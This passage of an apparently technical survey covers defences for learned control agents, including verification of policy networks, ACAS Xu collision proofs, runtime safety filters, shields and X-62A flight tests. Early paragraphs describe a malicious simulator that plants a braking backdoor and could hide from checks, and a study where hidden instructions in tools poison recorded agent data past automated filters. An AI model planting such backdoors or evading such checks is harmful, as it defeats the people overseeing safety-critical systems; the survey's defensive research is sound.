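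If developers train the agent in an independent simulator that has not been tampered with, Daze cannot plant hidden behaviour. If they only test the agent there, they will probably learn little, because the trigger is unlikely to appear. An independent simulator could also supply the clean runs that the runtime detectors need. Developers could also replay training actions in it and look for steps where the original simulator produced a different result. Deliberate random noise would cause differences too, so they would first have to turn it off, and a careful attacker might design Daze to stop whenever the noise is off.

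Accurate provenance records can also fail to reveal poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues studied the case where developers collect their own training data by recording a strong language-model agent as it carries out tasks. An attacker who controls a tool or web page that the agent uses can hide instructions there. The agent follows them, and the model trained on its recorded actions learns the same behaviour. In the retail tasks, this produced 200 poisoned examples. The most sensitive of four automated filters caught 21% of them and wrongly flagged half of the clean data. That would leave 158 poisoned examples. In the study's experiments with direct poisoning, 100 were enough to create a backdoor that worked 97% of the time.

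## Proving and explaining what a policy will do

Random tests and searches for hidden triggers can miss failures. Verification proves mathematically that a policy, or the closed loop it forms with its environment, satisfies a stated property under stated assumptions. The proof covers every input in a chosen region, so a sound proof of safe behaviour also rules out any harmful backdoor whose trigger lies in that region.

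### Three questions for a verifier

The methods that Marzari and colleagues survey answer three different questions about a trained policy.

| Type of verification | Question | What engineers must supply | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-decision | Can any input in this region produce a forbidden action? | The policy f, a region of inputs X, and a set of forbidden outputs Y | NP-hard |
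| Closed-loop | Can any run reach an unsafe state? | The policy, a set of starting states, the unsafe states, and a model of how the surroundings respond | Grows quickly with the length of the run and the detail of the model |
| Enumeration | Where are all the inputs that produce a forbidden action? | f, X and Y, as for a single decision | #P-hard if the answer has to be exact |

For the braking agent, X might be every combination of readings with a crossing pedestrian 10 to 12 metres ahead and a speed of 30 to 40 km/h. Y would be every output that ranks "leave the brake alone" highest. The policy violates the property if at least one x in X has f(x) in Y. Enumeration means finding every such x, which is the set {x in X : f(x) in Y}.

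No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem quickly. The worst-case running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially with the number of non-linear units in the network. #P-hard problems involve counting all the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

Tools also differ in what their answers guarantee. A sound tool never reports a proof of a false property. A complete tool eventually either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks it. Probabilistic tools gain speed by allowing a small, stated chance of error, much as smoothing certificates do when engineers estimate them from a limited number of episodes.

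### Bounding a network's output

Many policy networks are built from units called ReLUs. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny policy with two of them:

y = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

Here x is a sensor reading between −1 and 1, and the car brakes when y is above 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the car brakes for every x in that range.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest values of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.2) between 0 and 0.8. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is too low for the proof. y never actually falls below 0.5, but the method combines the smallest value of ReLU(x), which occurs only when x is 0 or less, with the largest value of ReLU(x − 0.2), which occurs only when x is 1.

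Splitting the range into pieces reduces the error:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.2) | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 |

The bound is positive on every piece, so the car always brakes. A single split at 0.2 would not have been enough, because the bound for the range from 0.2 to 1 is −0.1. Branch-and-bound tools automate this process by repeatedly splitting any piece with an inconclusive bound until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

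The number of pieces can grow very quickly. The braking policy has 15 inputs, so halving the range of each one gives 32,768 pieces, and halving each range again gives over a billion. A tool can instead split on whether each ReLU is on or off, but n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same x. Over the whole range, ReLU(x) is at least 0.4x, and ReLU(x − 0.2) is at most 0.4x + 0.4. Therefore

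y ≥ 0.5 + 0.4x − (0.4x + 0.4) = 0.1

and no splits are needed. The slope of 0.4 in the first line was a choice. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, but a slope of 0 brings the bound on y back down to −0.3, and a slope of 1 lowers it to −0.5. A tool called α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically and splits only when they are not enough. It won the annual competition for such tools in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In the survey's tests on reinforcement learning policies, tools based on bounds also outperformed exact solvers by a growing margin as the number of properties increased.

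### How far single-decision proofs reach

The competition's best-known benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Early attempts to check their properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each check.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the properties checked on it allowed only one pixel of an image to change. The size of the input region being checked can matter as much as the size of the network. *PREMAP* (2024) tests a network with six layers of 100 units that classifies handwritten digits, and looks for regions of inputs that the network is guaranteed to classify correctly. When a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the middle of the image could take any values, the method found one region covering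 essentially all of the correctly classified patterns in under three seconds. With a 4 × 4 patch, the regions it found after almost nine minutes covered only 43% of them. A guarantee against small backdoor patches is therefore possible in principle, but it became much harder to obtain when the patch grew by seven pixels.

Proofs about policies that use cameras are also difficult, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian. One competition benchmark, for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, avoids this problem by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the scene. A proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

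A safety engineer who relies on a proof also relies on the verifier that produced it, which may contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes a benchmark in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

### Mapping where a policy fails

A yes-or-no answer can leave out useful information. In one test with a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the policy did not always choose the required action in a region. *PREMAP*'s method found two smaller regions where the policy was certain to choose that action, and these made up about 95% of the states where it chose correctly. Engineers could use these results to decide where the policy needs more training or where another system should take over.

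The survey compares four enumeration methods using results from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025). In each test, the methods map the states that lead to one chosen action, such as firing a lander's main engine, but they can also map the states that lead to a forbidden action. The percentages are the estimated share of the true region that each method found, based on 10,000 random samples. The target was 90% for the two aircraft tasks and 75% for the others.

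| Task | Hidden layers | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 1 layer of 21 units | 100% in 6,352 s | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole | 2 layers of 64 | Cannot handle it | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 layers of 64 | Cannot handle it | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
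| Joining a lead aircraft | 2 layers of 256 | Cannot handle it | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

The exact method needed an hour and three-quarters for a network with one layer of 21 units. PREMAP is sound, so every state inside its regions leads to the chosen action. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe are probabilistic, and at most 0.5% of the volume they reported was wrong in these tests. In the task of joining a lead aircraft, RF-ProVe described the region with 136 boxes, compared with 1,002 for PREMAP and 4,929 for ε-ProVe, which ran into memory problems before it reached the target.

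RF-ProVe starts with 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate those that lead to the chosen action from those that do not. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes. The program keeps a box only if it contains enough random points and every one of them leads to the action. The number of points needed is

n = ln(δ) / ln(R)

where R is the required purity and δ is the accepted chance of error. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. The reasoning is that if more than 0.5% of a box were wrong, the chance that 1,379 random points would all miss the wrong part is less than 0.995^1,379, or about 0.1%.

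That level of purity is good enough for debugging but not for a safety claim. If a policy visited all states in a box evenly and the box had 0.5% errors, one decision in 200 would be wrong, or one every 20 seconds at ten decisions a second. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because a policy does not visit states evenly, and an attacker might steer it into the part of the box where the errors are.

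Missing coverage also matters if engineers use these methods to mark forbidden actions, because a map that finds 90% of the dangerous region leaves the other 10% looking safe. An outer approximation avoids this by including every dangerous state and some harmless ones. *PREMAP* reports outer approximations for the last three tasks in the table that were about 25% too large and took between 11 and 72 seconds each. Engineers who want a conservative warning should use the outer map for dangerous actions and the inner map for safe ones.

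### From one decision to a whole run

Closed-loop verification has to follow the consequences of each action. In reachability analysis, a tool starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the policy could take anywhere in the set, and uses a model of the environment to calculate a new set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for each step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run of that length can reach one.

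The errors can build up quickly. Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the policy steers it back by half its distance from the centre. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. For the first step, simple interval arithmetic adds a position between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5, because it includes the case of a car on the left that steers further left. After ten steps, the range extends 58 metres on each side. Linear bounds avoid the problem in this example because they preserve the link between position and correction, but real policies and vehicles are not linear, so some error remains and tends to grow with the length of the run.

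Engineers can also check rules about the order of events, such as "do not enter the junction until the light is green". They write the rule in temporal logic and combine it with the model of the task, but the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. The survey found no standard benchmarks for closed-loop verification, so tools are hard to compare. The best-documented case of verification concerns aircraft.

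### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that gives turning instructions to an unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled the task as an MDP and specified the transition probabilities, so they could compute a policy by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, instead of having the aircraft learn by trial and error. The result was a very large table of rules. To save memory, researchers proposed compressing the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Once a second, the relevant network selects a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or no turn.

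These networks became a standard test for single-decision verification. One property requires the network to order a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still allow a collision, because the turn might come too late or a later instruction might reverse it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the controlled aircraft followed every instruction exactly and immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the other aircraft flew straight. Each run started with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart and counted as a collision if they came within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation.

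The method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. The policy then behaves like a finite table.
2. Divide all the collision states into cells. The coarsest grid had 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Run the networks on those states to see which would really have produced the instruction that leads to the cell.
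4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be a valid starting point.
5. Replay any path found this way in the original system, without rounding. If there is no collision, make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute.

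In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the slower one was already moving clear of its path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the failure.

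They then tested whether random simulation would have found these problems. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and another 100 in which their altitudes converged. At the same altitude, the batches averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 runs. With converging altitudes, they averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so at least 93 of those 100 batches had no collisions.

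The collisions that simulation did find were also less varied. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, the fastest one that the system failed to protect in simulation was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882. When their altitudes were converging, the fastest in simulation was flying at 343 feet per second, and the backward search found a failure at 964.

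An earlier evaluation of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters and compared the number of near collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as the approach from behind shows.

Bak and Tran did prove that no collision state was reachable when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the other aircraft's speed within the system's range. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. The system's full range for the protected aircraft starts at 100 feet per second, and the failure at 964 was just below the proved range.

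Even this proof applies only to the rounded system, so an operator would have to deploy the rounding step along with the networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second, while two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to continuous time. Sensor noise, delays and a manoeuvring intruder would make the task harder, and they accept that no system could guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that was trying to collide.

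The networks came from an early prototype, so these failures are not evidence that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

Other researchers had proved a simpler horizontal system safe by working forwards, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. That took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. However, the forward method can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran assumed did not occur.

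### Learned certificates

Engineers can try to prove a policy safe without following every run by looking for a barrier certificate. This is a function B that is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. If no single step of the closed loop can take the system from B ≥ 0 to B < 0, no run can become unsafe, however long it lasts.

For the car that steers halfway back to the centre of its lane at each step, B(x) = 1 − x² works, where x is the distance from the centre in metres. If B is at least 0, the car is within 1 metre of the centre. After the next step it is within 0.5 metres, so B is at least 0.75. This proves that a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre forever. The interval method could not prove this for even one step.

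A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the lane example, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

For most realistic systems nobody can guess such a certificate, so researchers train a neural network to act as one and then use a verifier to check that it meets the conditions throughout a region. If the check fails, the policy may still be safe, because a different certificate might have worked. Marzari and colleagues point out that learning a certificate shifts the burden of verification to the certificate, which is itself a network that needs its own proof. Engineers can also use barrier functions at runtime to correct unsafe actions.

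So far these proofs cover very small systems. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, for a drone that moves in two dimensions, has 275 parameters in total. Another set has between 1,000 and 4,000. The drone benchmark also replaces the laws of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof would apply to the approximation. The reality gap remains unless engineers can bound the approximation's error and include that bound in the proof.

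### Memory, transformers and teams

The braking policy receives its last five readings at every step and has no other memory. A recurrent policy carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed so far, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. Verifying such a policy requires working out which hidden states can occur. A tool can enclose them in a simple box, but the box will probably include combinations that no real history could produce, so the tool may report failures that cannot happen. Checking only histories of a fixed length can miss failures that take longer to develop.

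Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can take in histories of varying length directly. Attention is not made of straight-line pieces like a ReLU, so fixing each unit as on or off does not reduce the network to simple arithmetic. Newer bounding methods can handle attention in small networks. The networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists at least a dozen properties from this benchmark that only one tool could prove, each in less than 1.5 seconds. Single-decision proofs for small transformers are therefore improving, but enumeration is further behind. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), which speeds up PREMAP, leaves transformers and larger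 image networks to future work.

Agents in a team may each make acceptable decisions that are unacceptable in combination. Two robots might each have permission to enter an empty doorway and collide because they enter together. Checking each agent separately is fast, and it is enough for safety rules that apply to each agent alone, such as a speed limit. For rules about the whole team, the verifier has to consider joint states, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Marzari and colleagues leave open the question of when separate checks are enough. An opponent makes the problem harder still, because the proof has to cover every strategy the opponent might choose. Bak and Tran avoided this by assuming that the other aircraft flew straight.

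### What explanations add

A proof does not show why a policy acts as it does, and many policies are too large to prove anything useful about. Some researchers therefore try to make policies understandable, for example by training a decision tree to imitate the network. A tree consists of simple questions, such as "Is the pedestrian less than 12 metres away?", and each path through it ends in an action. People can read a small tree. A verifier can also check it quickly, because each path usually corresponds to a range of values for each input.

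A proof about the tree does not apply to the network it imitates. At ten decisions a second, a tree that agreed with the network on 99% of decisions would still differ from it about once every ten seconds, and the disagreements might be concentrated in unusual situations. Engineers could solve this by deploying the tree itself, if it performs well enough. That may be difficult for complex tasks, because a tree that copies every detail of a large network can become too big to read.

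Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain something simpler than the policy. Their trees describe a shield, a safety filter that blocks risky actions using a finite model of the task and a logical safety rule. The explanation has three levels. Suppose a car is at position 3, there is an obstacle at position 7, and someone asks why the car may not keep its speed:

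- The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
- The second explains that only braking is allowed, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
- The third shows what would happen otherwise. The car would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

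Their hardest motorway test had three lanes and variable speed, and its shield was a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree that represented the table exactly had 555 nodes (questions and answers). When the tree was split into two levels, the first-level tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged about 45. With two lanes, the table had 3,553 entries and the single tree had 113 nodes, while the first-level tree had 9 and the second-level trees averaged 33.

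The trees are exact, so they do not have the imitation problem. They are small partly because people supplied useful measurements for the trees' questions, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. But they explain only which actions the shield allows, not why the policy might choose badly among them. If the shield's model overestimates how well the brakes work, the trees will clearly explain a wrong rule.

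Saliency maps are a more common way to explain policies that use images. They highlight the parts of an observation that most affect the output, often by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can be misleading because it describes only small changes around one observation. Consider a backdoored policy that brakes when y is above 0:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(10t − 9)

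Here t is the strength of a trigger, from 0 to 1. Without the trigger, a small change in t has no effect, so the saliency map would show that the policy ignores t. Yet the policy stops braking once t reaches 0.95. A verifier would find this quickly. Its first lower bound for y is −0.5, which is inconclusive, but testing t = 1 gives a counterexample.

Saliency maps can also lead people to invent reasons for a policy's actions, so they are better for suggesting experiments than for justifying trust. If a map highlights a pedestrian, an observer may conclude that the policy brakes because it recognises people, when it might be responding to the contrast between dark clothes and a pale road. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the clothes or the road and seeing whether the action changes.

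User studies are needed to test whether explanations help people. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in a tree and left a user study to future work. A smaller tree is probably easier to read, but a reader may still be unable to predict what the car will do next or know when to intervene.

A good study would measure those abilities as well as confidence, and could adapt Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Researchers could show some participants trees from an accurate shield and others trees from a shield whose model uses a braking distance that is too short, then ask everyone which situations the car could handle safely. If both groups were equally confident, the trees would not have helped them judge the car.

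## Runtime checks that can override the agent

Engineers who cannot prove that a policy is safe can put a simpler program, called a safety filter, between the policy and the controls. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that fail the check. The safety argument then rests mainly on the filter, which may be small enough to verify. Such filters were used before learned agents existed. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on some military jets that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground. Waymo's validation layer and the kill switches on trading systems have a similar purpose.

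A filter has three parts. A monitor estimates the current state and predicts the effect of the proposed action. A switching condition determines whether the predicted effect is acceptable. If it isn't, a backup action replaces the proposed one.

### A stopping-distance filter

The switching condition has to account for future states as well as the current one. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, a car 5 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but it is certain to crash.

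Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

If the filter checks ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres before the next check. The filter should therefore let the policy maintain the car's speed only if the gap is at least 45.3 metres, and should otherwise brake fully.

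This calculation does not depend on how the policy works, so the filter would stop even a car whose policy had a backdoor that prevented it from braking, if the filter measured the gap correctly.

### Four designs and the models they need

| Design | What engineers must supply | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A backup controller and the set of states from which it can recover | Switches to the backup if the predicted next state is outside the set |
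| Shield | A finite model of the transitions that matter for safety, and a logical rule | Blocks actions that could lead to a violation of the rule |
| Barrier-function filter | Equations of motion and a barrier function | Adjusts the action so that the system does not approach a limit too quickly |
| Predictive filter | A model fast enough to simulate ahead at every step, and a known safe end state | Allows an action only if a safe plan would still exist afterwards |

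The stopping-distance filter is a simple case of Simplex. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to predict the state one step ahead and pass the action through unchanged if that state is safe. The hard part is working out which states the backup can still recover from. If engineers overestimate that set, the filter acts too late, and if they underestimate it, the filter interrupts the policy unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on Simplex but still recommends the design for computers with little processing power.

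A barrier-function filter acts earlier and more gently than Simplex. For the car, let B be the gap minus the stopping distance, and suppose the filter lets B shrink by at most 10% per step. At a steady 20 m/s, B shrinks by 2 metres per step, so the filter brakes lightly once B falls below 20 metres, at a gap of 63.3 metres. Simplex would do nothing until the gap was about 45 metres and then brake fully.

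Predictive filters are more flexible because they search for a safe plan at each step, but they need more computation. A plan that breaks no rules may still be poor, such as one that weaves within a lane. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a requirement that the system settle towards a chosen path, and demonstrates it on a driver-assistance task.

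### When a filter costs no performance

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a filter can make an agent safer without making it worse at its task in the long run, though people often assume otherwise.

The proof uses the largest safe set, Ω*, which contains every state from which some policy is certain to avoid failure forever. For the car and the obstacle, Ω* contains every combination of speed and gap that leaves enough room to stop. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is also in Ω*. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe.

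The agent trains with the filter in place, as though it were part of the environment. If a perfect filter exists, training starts inside Ω*, rewards are bounded, and the environment's rules do not change over time, then:

1. The system never leaves Ω*, even early in training.
2. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

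The third result follows from the filter's two properties. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter leaves it unchanged and it achieves its full return. No filtered policy can do better, because every filtered policy is itself safe.

Engineers have to keep the filter after training because the agent may never learn to avoid proposing the actions it blocks. If the agent proposes to accelerate towards a wall, the filter brakes instead, so the agent never experiences the crash. Daze, the malicious simulator, similarly gives the agent a second chance whenever it fails to brake.

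Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In one task, the robot drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall was a violation.

One study compared two filters that shared a backup policy learned by reinforcement learning. The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the simulation ended with the robot in a known safe state, such as a standstill.

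The rollout filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either an ordinary algorithm or CPO, a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the rollout filter also made learning much faster, probably because it prevented the crashes that come from trying to go faster. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, since the backup policy had already learned in the simulator.

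### Whether a perfect filter exists

The value-based filter allowed violations. The rollout filter could be too strict, because it blocks any action from which its own backup policy cannot recover, even if a better backup policy could. Its zero violations also depended on accurate predictions of the robot's motion, which are much easier to get when the robot is simulated.

Oh and colleagues note that exact calculation of the safe set does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, while Safety Gymnasium has more than 40. Describing just two cars takes eight dimensions, because each car has a two-dimensional position, a heading and a speed.

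Real filters therefore need safety margins, which can reduce performance. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop. A filter that always assumed a wet road would brake for a stationary queue 33 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. It would not be a perfect filter for the dry road, so the theorem would not guarantee that braking early left performance unchanged.

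Requiring certainty creates another problem. If the brakes have any chance of failing completely, then no car moving towards an obstacle is in Ω*, and the safe set might contain only parked cars. Engineers who want the car to move have to accept some probability of failure.

### Shields that allow a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even if the chance is tiny. Some practical shields instead check whether each action adds too much risk by itself, but small risks add up over many steps.

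Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee that the total probability of failure stays within a limit without interfering with some safe policies. In their counterexample, a car is equally likely to be sent down road A or road B. Each road offers a safe action and a reckless one that always ends in a crash, and the limit is a 50% chance of crashing. A policy that is reckless on only one road is within the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both always crashes. When the car is on road A, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done on road B, so it has to block the reckless action on at least one road. This interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

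Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their pessimistic shield is based on worst-case assumptions about the paths the agent did not take. It is safe, but in their tests it allowed only the same actions as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield is based on best-case assumptions and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, with a weaker guarantee. A saturated shield is safe, and allowing any further policy would break the limit. The approximations to it that they built from logs of past behaviour were safe and much less restrictive than the pessimistic shield, but could require very large logs.

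*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dilemma by making the agent divide up its risk in advance. Before the fork, the agent would have to assign its whole risk allowance to road A or road B, or split it between them. The shield can then use the allowance for each road to permit every safe policy and no unsafe one. But the agent has to choose these allowances as well as its actions, so engineers cannot simply put the shield around a finished policy.

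This method also handles uncertainty in transition probabilities estimated from data. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of failure, and an action has caused no failures in 1,000 trials. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A robust shield uses that upper bound, whereas a shield that relied on the observed rate would treat the action as free of risk. Each use of the action subtracts 0.3 percentage points from the 1% allowance, so only 0.1% remains after three uses and the shield blocks a fourth. With 100,000 failure-free trials, the agent could take the action more than 300 times.

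In the experiments, shields based on observed rates sometimes broke the safety limit. The robust shields kept to it, and the agents' returns improved with more data. However, if the data come from a simulator, these intervals account for the limited number of trials but not for the reality gap.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, go further and estimate the safe set itself from data. Their method still needs an initial set of safe states and a suitable mathematical description of the task, and its guarantee covers only a set fixed in advance. If the shield keeps reusing the same data to update its safe set during operation, they call it a practical template rather than a certified shield.

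### When the policy and the filter make the same mistake

All of these filters depend on what the monitor observes. Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 20% too long. A true gap of 40 metres appears as 48, which is above the 45.3 metres the filter requires, so the filter lets the car keep its speed. Even if the car braked immediately, it would hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

A policy that uses the same sensor as the filter is likely to make the same mistake. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two protections that appear to be separate. An attacker can cause one, for example by delaying a distance reading that both the policy and the filter use.

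If engineers know that the error never exceeds 20%, they can require a reading of 54.4 metres instead of 45.3, which makes the car brake early whenever the sensor is accurate. They can also give the filter a second sensor and use the shorter of the two readings. Suppose each sensor reads dangerously long in one approach out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million approaches. But if a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both fail about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Two sensors of different types are therefore usually better than two copies of one. Adding a second sensor also increases unnecessary braking, because either sensor can trigger it.

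The same problem can affect software. In their survey of learned simulators, Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and internal representations can make a system's predictions and its safety checks fail together. A backup policy trained in the same simulator as the main policy may make the same errors about friction. If that simulator contains Daze, the backup could also learn the same backdoor.

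### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The best-documented flights of learned agents under runtime protection took place on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight controllers. AI agents flew it 12 times in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the dogfighting agents learned from rewards in billions of simulations. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the developers added one before live dogfights.

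The aircraft also had an automatic system that monitored more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. If the aircraft approached one, a "safety trip" disconnected the experimental controller, stabilised the jet and gave control to a safety pilot. This system dated from the late 1990s and did not depend on the agents. The pilots also had their own way to disconnect the AI.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the programme made 21 test flights and then staged dogfights against crewed F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the pilots never had to use the safety switch in the dogfights. An Air Force commander told The Debrief that the agents broke no training rules.

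This is good evidence that engineers can test learned agents on a fast aircraft without an accident, but weaker evidence about the agents themselves. The teams changed the agents between flights, sometimes within hours. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a pilot taking over, its takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Automatic safety trips may also have occurred even though the pilots never used the switch, and the rate of those trips would be a better measure of the agents' reliability.

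The tests have become harder since then. The Aviationist (2026) reported more than 100 test points for agents that evade simulated missiles. Another agent intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times using live sensor data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The aircraft still carries safety pilots.

Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual filter on the same aircraft in September 2024. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

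command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = exp(−β × h)

λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit (h = 0), where the backup takes over. The constant β determines how abruptly control shifts.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, pilots tried to break the limits. The filter kept the aircraft inside its altitude limits and out of restricted airspace. It limited g-force by capping the command, but the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues still counted all 14 as successes. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

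These flights tested the filter with a human pilot, not a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a similar filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in an X-62A simulation.

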